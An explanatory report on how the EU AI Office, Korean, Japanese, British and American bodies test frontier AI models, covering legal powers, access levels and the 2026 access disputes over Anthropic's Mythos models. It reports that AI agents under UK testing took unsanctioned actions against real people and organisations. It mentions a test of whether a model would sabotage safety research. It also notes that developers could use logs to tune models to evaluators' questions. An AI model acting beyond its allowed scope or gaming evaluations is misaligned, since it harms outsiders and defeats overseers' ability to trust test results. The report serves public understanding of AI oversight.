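# AI testing bodies under binding law: the EU AI Office and the safety institutes of Korea and Japan

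## What government AI testing bodies do and what a law can add

A government AI testing body is a public office that studies and tests the most capable AI models, mainly for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many of these offices are called AI safety institutes (AISIs) or something similar. Britain opened its institute in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with similar organisations, including France and Japan.

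Most government AI testing bodies test a model with the permission of the company that built it, and the company can later withdraw that permission. Three bodies work under a statute about AI: the EU AI Office, Korea's AI Safety Institute (KAISI) and Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The three statutes differ widely. The Commission can demand information from a company and fine it. In Korea, a ministry enforces the law rather than the institute. The Japanese law carries no penalties. What a statute changes for testers depends on what they are trying to find out and on how they manage where no statute exists.

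### Testing for dangerous abilities

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To evaluate a dangerous ability, testers give the model a harmful task, or a harmless imitation of one, and record how far it gets.

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), built a mock network named Zero Energy to test whether AI models can break into computer systems. The network has stronger security controls than an earlier version and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke into the network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do, which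 depends on how well the safeguards hold.

The simplest reason to test a model before release is that a later warning comes when people can already misuse it. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make a model behave as it does) for anyone to download. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee call such models difficult to control once released.

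There is also a technical reason to test a model before its commercial release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the commercial product's safeguards can hide the model's real abilities, and that limits on the number of queries may leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

The case for outside testing is that someone without a stake in the release date should be able to check the model. A developer has an interest in the results, and it can publish only its best runs or only results with the safeguards switched on. Outside testers also bring methods that the developer's staff may not have thought of. Outsiders are not necessarily better testers overall, because the developer's staff know the model best and usually have access to it for far longer.

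### What a tester can see

The value of a test depends on how much of the model the tester can access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: black-box (the model's answers only), grey-box (some of its internals) and white-box (all of its internals). A slightly finer scale is useful.

The shallowest form of testing is ordinary querying, in which the tester types prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. This is enough to find obvious hazards and some jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Finding no problems this way is poor evidence of safety, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries on average, a tester who asks 10,000 times still has about a 37 percent chance of never seeing one.

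Testers learn more when they can query a model without its safeguards. Companies usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters over its inputs and outputs. A company can give testers a version without the refusal training and switch the filters off. The testers can then estimate how much harm the model could do if every protection failed. By comparing the results with those from the protected version, they can also estimate how much the protections reduce that harm.

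The next level of access is to the model's internal state. The tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and so estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. The tester may also read the activations, the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it works, and look for signs of lying, for example. Charnock and colleagues also include fine-tuning at this level, in which the tester trains the model a little more on chosen data to bring out abilities that prompts alone do not reveal. They report that attacks on a model's internals can uncover dangerous behaviour that questioning misses.

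Access to weights and source code lets testers do still more. A tester who holds the weights can run the model on government machines, alter it at will, and repeat the test a year later, after the company has moved on to another version. The source code shows how the filters work and how the surrounding software turns a model into an agent that can use tools. That software can change performance a good deal even when the model stays the same. But giving testers the weights creates another copy that someone could steal. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can do much of this work on the company's premises, or through a connection that leaves the weights on the company's servers, so full access to a model's internals doesn't require holding a copy.

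Training records are documents about the model, so a company could hand them over without giving any access to the model itself. They can show which topics the developer excluded from the training data, how much material with both peaceful and harmful uses got past the filters, and how the developer selected the rest. A tester can use them to work out what the model may have learned, and so what to test for. The same goes for the company's own test results, which developers sometimes share with very little detail. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. That was better than nothing, but METR had to trust that it was accurate.

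Deep access to a model is of little use if evaluators don't have enough time to test it. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and the testing firm Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who say that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones. During a longer period, however, the company may keep changing the model, so that the version it sells differs from the one evaluators tested.

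The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the risk. Auditors would see only the model's answers after a minor update, but would get full access to a model with a sudden jump in ability. Companies will object that deep access exposes trade secrets and ties up their staff. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle the same problem with confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire. This is probably right for documents but less obviously so for model weights, which are worth much more to a thief than most of what an auditor sees.

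### Testing by agreement

The institutes began with the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where companies agreed to voluntary testing before deployment. Britain set up its institute that month, and the United States soon set up its own inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. There were early doubts about the voluntary arrangement. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that a committee of MPs was worried by press reports that the British institute could not get access to some developers' models.

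The American agreements show how such an arrangement works. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, and the Trump administration later renegotiated their terms, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government staff test models before public release and may continue testing them afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI, the American testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

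Voluntary agreements can give a testing body deep and early access, but it cannot compel a company that refuses, because no federal statute requires developers to sign one.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the center's condition in November 2026. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's. One director had lost the job within days of being hired, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute was filling in as director.

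The center had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had begun to ask why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had recently become involved and that center officials were to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the center more money. On 24 November the center did ask for public comment on draft guidance about testing, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), though this falls well short of publishing test results.

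The British institute is better funded and steadier, but in 2026 an agreement did not secure its access to models either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access was restored after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that Washington had dropped the request. Neither the institute nor the British government had done anything to lose access, and British law gave them no way to insist on it. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's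 arrangements.

### Access, compulsion and independence

These troubles are of different kinds, and it is easier to compare one body with another if the kinds have names.

A tester's access can range from ordinary queries to a model's weights, source code and internal state. For each body, it matters both what it may see and when. A right to inspect a model is much less useful six months after the model goes on sale than a month before release.

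Compulsion is a legal power to require information, access or corrective steps, with a penalty for refusal. If a statute requires companies to cooperate but nothing happens to those that refuse, the tester still relies on goodwill.

A testing body is independent if it is free from the companies it tests and from political direction of its findings. Its independence depends on who controls its budget and appointments, as well as who can overrule it. A government that dislikes the body's results can cut its funding or leave the director's post vacant without suppressing the results themselves.

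A body can do well on one of these and badly on another. The American center has had better access than many testers, but it cannot compel companies to cooperate, and critics now doubt its independence. These factors also affect one another. A tester that depends on a company's goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to be gentle about the current one. Compulsion would remove that reason, but it would not protect the tester from its own government. It may even make interference more likely, since ministers have more reason to interfere with an office that can hurt a large company.

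### Three things a law can do

A law on AI testing can create a testing body, give a body powers, or put duties on companies. One statute may do all three, but any of them can exist without the others.

In its reply to an earlier committee of MPs, the British government promised to place its AI institute on a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary role with developers. Such a law would have made the institute more independent, because it would have been harder to abolish, but by itself the law would have left companies as free to refuse testing as before.

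A law can also oblige companies to assess their models and manage the risks without giving any public office the power to check. The EU was in roughly this position for a year. Duties on providers (the companies that develop models and place them on the market under their own names) began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Until then, the AI Office could talk to companies informally but could not compel them.

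Each of the three testing bodies is older than the statute it now works under. If the statutes have made a difference to testing, it must be mostly through the powers and duties they contain, or the security they give to the existing offices.

| Statute | Passed | In force | Testing body and its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; powers to enforce them from 2 August 2026 | EU AI Office, January 2024, by a Commission decision |
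| Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | KAISI, November 2024 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | May 2025 | In part from June 2025; in full from 1 September 2025 | J-AISI, February 2024 |

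## The EU AI Act and the AI Office's power to question, test and fine

Most of the EU AI Act covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. One chapter covers the general-purpose models that many of these products are built on, and only the Commission enforces the rules for those models. The Act gives some powers to "the Commission" and others to "the AI Office", but the distinction matters little because the Act defines any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

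### Which models the Act covers

*Article 75*, a page on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, quotes the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that the rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, whatever its home country.

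Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act's definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

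Nobody can measure such a risk directly, so the Act also presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in under two weeks. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

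The threshold is useful because a company can calculate how much computation a model will use before training ends. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold, based on factors such as test results, the number of users and the tools a model can operate.

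When the Act starts to apply to a model depends largely on what "placing on the market" means. Selling access to a model plainly counts. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, under which a developer also places a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that uses its most capable model only within its own EU offices might therefore still come under the Act. However, this reading rests on a recital, and recitals do not create duties by themselves.

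Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act only partly supports this. The power to evaluate covers general-purpose AI models, and the definition excludes models still in development. But providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that stem from development as well as from sale, and the duty to notify can arise before launch. Both the Office and a company that wanted to refuse it early access would have a respectable case.

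### What providers have to do

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a provider must keep technical documentation, including details of how it developed the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can do and to meet their own duties. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

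Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, which reproduces the law, providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

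The company does all this testing itself or pays someone else to do it. Neither article requires the company to give its model to the AI Office before release or to wait for approval. The Office's testing powers are for checking the company's work, mostly afterwards.

Both articles are short and general, and the Code of Practice adds the practical detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last for models with systemic risk. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and will have to explain themselves in greater detail.

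Signing the code does not protect a company from enforcement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states in a recital that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect". In particular, they give no presumption of conformity, under which an authority treats a company as compliant because it follows an approved standard. A provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance if the code has been officially assessed as adequate, but the Commission can still find that the provider has broken the Act. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such a code by implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the detail of a law.

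The duties date from August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce them from August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025, according to Sorena AI's *EU AI Act Chapter V* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor. This extension will matter less and less for models that companies host themselves, because they replace those often, but it matters more for open-weight models, which people can go on using for years. It also gives companies some reason to describe a new model as an update of an old one.

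### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any further information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider must supply the information. It may answer through lawyers but stays responsible for what they send.

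Under Article 91, the Commission can request training records, internal test results and safety procedures without accessing the model itself. It can send such a request only to the provider, so it cannot use Article 91 to question a cloud company that hosts the model or an outside firm that tested it. The request must also be for checking compliance, not simply for learning about AI risks.

The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the Office, offers a way around the second limit. If the panel makes a reasoned request, the Commission may ask a provider for information the panel needs for its own tasks. The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

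Outsiders can also warn the Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a complaints channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model and believe its provider is breaking the rules. People who work with AI providers can also report wrongdoing confidentially. These channels may prove as useful as the panel, since someone inside a company can know about a failed test that appears in no document the Office has requested.

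The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In some other parts of EU law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" and must answer only a formal decision, but Article 91 makes no such distinction.

### Evaluations and access to the model

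*Article 92* of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for an evaluation. The Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks across the EU, without first asking for documents. The article gives an alert from the scientific panel as a typical trigger for a risk investigation, but the words "in particular" show that the Office can start one without an alert. Before an evaluation on either ground, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

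Christoph describes the powers in Articles 91, 92 and 93 as a sequence designed to escalate. A compliance case would usually follow that sequence, but the Office can move faster. If it fears that a new model can help people build biological weapons, it can go straight to testing.

Article 92 allows access through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send queries to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is loose enough that a company could offer the API its paying customers use and claim to have complied.

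The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes that much harder. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" and then lists what this may include:

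- queries through an API, and internal access
- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the tester interacts with it

The Commission may also request every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation does not set this as an upper limit. If staff can query a version of the model without its safeguards, the Commission can ask for that version. A company would struggle to argue that a tool is too sensitive for a government evaluator when hundreds of its engineers use it every day.

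The word "appropriate" still limits what the Commission can demand. Ordinary queries may be enough to check whether a provider's documents describe the model accurately, and a demand for the weights would then be hard to justify. Testers have good reason to look inside a model when they are estimating how often it gives a rare but dangerous answer. The Code of Practice uses the same word but leaves the first judgment of what is appropriate to the company, whereas under the regulation the Commission makes that judgment in a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and deadline.

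That decision can also set minimum speeds and volumes for queries, which addresses the query limits that Charnock and colleagues criticised in commercial products. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to a model, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Companies normally record the queries that reach their models. From those records, a provider could learn which dangers the evaluators were looking for and train the model to do well on those particular questions. In tests for biological or cyber weapons, the questions themselves might be sensitive. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, so a provider that gives outsiders access to its weights with the logs off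 has to trust the security of the Commission and of any experts working for it.

A provider might challenge the regulation itself, because Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, and the Commission cannot use an implementing act to give itself powers that the Act does not grant. A challenge over weights would probably fail, because Article 92's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad and many evaluations of a model require access to its internals. The regulation's rule on emergency measures is easier to challenge.

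### Corrective measures, emergencies and commitments

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request three kinds of measures from a provider once it has found a problem. It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU). If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Although the article calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

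The Commission's power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. The Commission can fine a company for doing its risk assessment badly. But to make the company reduce the risk, the Commission apparently has to carry out its own evaluation first or use the much heavier power to restrict or withdraw the model. Oddly, the text attaches no specific precondition to that heavier power, only the general one that a measure be "necessary and appropriate".

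In September 2026, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in response to a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents that models could be restricted, withdrawn or recalled "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall in connection with specific incidents. A company that runs a model on its own servers can recall it by switching off access. If the model is open-weight, the company can stop offering the download but cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

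The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures against a provider before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act.

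The power to order interim measures may be the Commission's fastest, but it has two weaknesses. It depends on an apparent breach, so it gives no clear basis for stopping a dangerous model whose provider has done everything the Act requires. Its legal basis is also weak. None of Articles 91 to 93 mentions interim measures, and Article 101 lets the Commission adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine. A company that had to cancel a launch would have a strong incentive to ask the Court of Justice whether a power to block products counts as a detailed arrangement. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, though the Commission could still fine the company for the underlying breach.

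A case can also end by agreement. During talks with the Office, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation.

For the Commission, a binding commitment is quicker than a contested case and may cover details it would not have thought to demand. The consequences of breaking one are less clear. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen a case that it closed after opening proceedings. But Article 101 provides for fines when a company ignores a measure that the Commission "requested", and it does not mention commitments that the company offered. The Commission could argue that a commitment counts as a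 requested measure, or it could start again with a formal request.

### Fines and the right to answer

Article 101 of the Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether the provider breaches the Act's relevant provisions, fails to answer a request for information or answers it incorrectly, ignores a requested measure, or fails to give access for an evaluation. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

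Published accounts differ on the maximum fine for refusals. Christoph gives 1 percent or €7.5 million for a company that fails to comply with a request for information or denies access to its model, while Stan gives only the higher figures. Article 101 supports the higher figures because it sets no separate maximum for refusals. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, attributes the lower figures to Article 99(5), which sets fines for giving false information to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI products.

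The maximum fine for refusing an evaluation is the same as for the breach the refusal is hiding. If it were lower, a company with something serious to hide could limit its losses by keeping the evaluators out.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the previous year's turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed sum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, and it could ruin a young company with little revenue. Above that threshold the percentage applies, and Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum for a fast-growing company is a smaller share of its current revenue. If revenue has doubled since then, that share is 1.5 percent. The EU's laws on online platforms and data protection allow larger fines, up to 6 and 4 percent of turnover respectively.

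When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also consider any commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice, which gives providers another modest reason to sign the code. The Court of Justice can review the fine and may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting documents. Three weeks is short for a dispute about how a model behaves, especially if the provider wants to repeat the Commission's tests. The provider can ask for more time, but the Commission may refuse if an extension would harm the investigation.

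A provider needs to see the evidence against it to defend itself, but that evidence may include the secrets of other companies, such as a competitor or a customer that complained. After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can therefore see every document they mention, with confidential passages blacked out. Only a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file, normally without redactions, and they may not pass its contents on to the provider. This protects secrets reasonably well, but it prevents the engineers who understand the model best from examining some of the evidence. Nobody on the provider's side can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with the scientific panel.

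The Commission has five years from a breach, or from the end of a continuing breach, to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, though the total normally can't exceed ten years. An invitation to talks also restarts it, so a company gains little by prolonging the talks in the hope that the period will expire.

### Dialogue before formal powers

The Office has said that it prefers to hold technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with a provider how the provider meets its duties, before using formal powers. Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act each allow a "structured dialogue" before the formal step. Before requesting access, for example, the Office can ask about internal testing, safeguards against systemic risks and other precautions. Under each article the Office "may" start a dialogue, so a provider cannot insist on one or treat its absence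 as a procedural defect.

The Office has good reasons to talk to a provider before using its formal powers. The provider knows its model far better than the Office does, and a conversation between engineers can clear up in an afternoon a misunderstanding that might take months to resolve by formal letter. A company may also fix a problem sooner if it does not have to admit to a breach. The Office also cannot run many full evaluations at once.

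The drawback is that an informal dialogue resembles the voluntary arrangements of the British and American institutes. The company can decline to answer and cannot be fined for that alone. Outsiders may never learn what the Office asked or what the company promised, because Articles 91 to 93 do not require publication. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them.

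The Office negotiates from a stronger position than an institute without a statute because both sides know it can follow an evasive answer with a formal request and a deadline. The size of this advantage depends on whether companies believe the Office will do so. The Act sets no limit on how long the Office may keep negotiating.

### What the Digital Omnibus added

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, left the powers over models largely unchanged but greatly enlarged the Office's role in supervising AI systems. In a chatbot, for example, the model is the trained network that produces the text, and the system is the product around it, including its interface, instructions and filters.

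The Office now has sole responsibility for most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, such as a developer's own chatbot. Exceptions include certain regulated products and systems that law enforcement bodies or courts use. If a retailer builds a customer service tool on another company's model, national authorities generally supervise the tool. The Office also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, the largest online platforms and search engines.

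CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes the new inspections and penalties as strengthening the Office's enforcement capabilities. This is true for AI systems, but the Office still lacks several of these new tools for the models on which those systems are built.

| Power | Over general-purpose models | Over AI systems under the Office's supervision |
|---|---|---|
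| Information | The provider must answer a request | The company may decline a simple request but must obey a formal decision |
| Entry to premises | No such power in Articles 91 to 93 | Inspections in the EU, with police help if a company obstructs them |
| Daily penalties for delay | Article 101 refers to them but does not create them | Up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover |
| Broken commitments | Article 101 does not list them as a ground for a fine | An express ground for a fine |
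| Publication | No duty in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 | The Office must publish commitments and findings of non-compliance |

The lack of daily penalties may be the most serious of these gaps. Once a company has paid a single fine for refusing, the Commission has to build a new case to apply more pressure, whereas a daily penalty keeps growing until the company complies. At 5 percent of average daily turnover, it would exceed the maximum single fine for model providers after about seven months.

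Some of the new powers may indirectly help the Office investigate models. A company that sells a chatbot usually keeps records about the product and the model in the same place, and officials who inspect the product may copy records relevant to their inquiry. The Omnibus allows the Office to use this information "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Since the rules on general-purpose models are in the same regulation, the Office could plausibly use what it finds in a case about the model. It could not openly use a chatbot inspection as a pretext for investigating the model, because it must state the subject and purpose of each inspection.

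Many of the rules that the Office would enforce against AI systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Bans on certain uses of AI already apply, as do most of the rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI.

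## Who was given access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

In April 2026, four months before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, Anthropic let UK AISI test its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but largely refused access to EU bodies. In September it gave a later Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Financial Times reported that it had withheld its newest one from the British before release. The details suggest that negotiation, more than the Commission's new powers, changed Anthropic's mind about Europe, although the timing also fits the start of those powers.

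Anthropic's permission matters more to testers because of the unusual way it releases its Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 says the company offers the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against dangerous uses in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those areas, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. A government tester could test Fable through an ordinary account, but the safeguards would block some of the tasks it most wanted to measure.

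### April to August: British testing and European refusals

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It gave UK AISI saved pre-release copies of the model as part of what AISI calls an ongoing collaboration. AISI used them to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer assigned it such research internally.

The institute also tested the model's hacking ability on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

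The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Even so, this was a public measurement from someone other than the developer, and the institute used it to urge organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems.

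Continued access was also useful, because AISI's published estimate would soon have been too low if Anthropic had handed over the model only once. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that the earlier version had always failed, in three of ten attempts. AISI notes that abilities can jump like this without a new model release.

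European officials could read the British results, but most could not run their own tests. The Commission said it would secure access if needed once its powers began in August, partly admitting that it could not insist on access in April. This promise committed the Commission to very little, because it would decide whether access was needed.

OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its own models. The offer made it harder to argue that no American developer could safely share such models with European officials. It also gave OpenAI a chance to look more cooperative than Anthropic, a close competitor, which may have been one reason for making it. But the Commission could not learn what Mythos could do by testing OpenAI's models, and a company that makes such an offer can choose which models to include and on what terms.

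By July UK AISI was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models in its cyber tests had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. This is much closer to the deep access that evaluators want than anything a customer can buy. This access also carries risks. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems, and found that AI agents under test had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

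According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the agents ran on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, afterwards defended the voluntary system, which was still giving his testers what they needed at the time, but would not rule out a law on testing before release.

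### September: ENISA receives Mythos 5 and Britain misses Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given UK AISI access to the model before the launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper claimed this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. If so, the institute must have been able to test both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 before their release.

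IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that similar American organisations did get access to the model. Anthropic's system card names METR as an outside tester of the model's ability to automate AI research, so it had some outside scrutiny before launch, though not from the British government. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites the Financial Times's sources, who said this caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute because British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist.

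ENISA received Mythos 5 in early September and was testing both it and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month. This was an improvement on April, but UK AISI had been testing Mythos 5 at least five weeks earlier, and Anthropic had already launched the model's successor. European testers could still learn much about what Mythos models can do, but they were too late to influence the release of Mythos 5.

Anthropic did not explain why it had kept Mythos 5.1 from the British, but pressure from Washington is one possible reason. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Later in September, the White House's wishes about British testing became public.

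Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for American testing to come first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior American official who defended the request to Politico on the grounds that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

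If the policy was as old as the official suggested, it could explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. But it would then be harder to explain why the British had Mythos Preview before release in the spring, unless American testers had already finished with it. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

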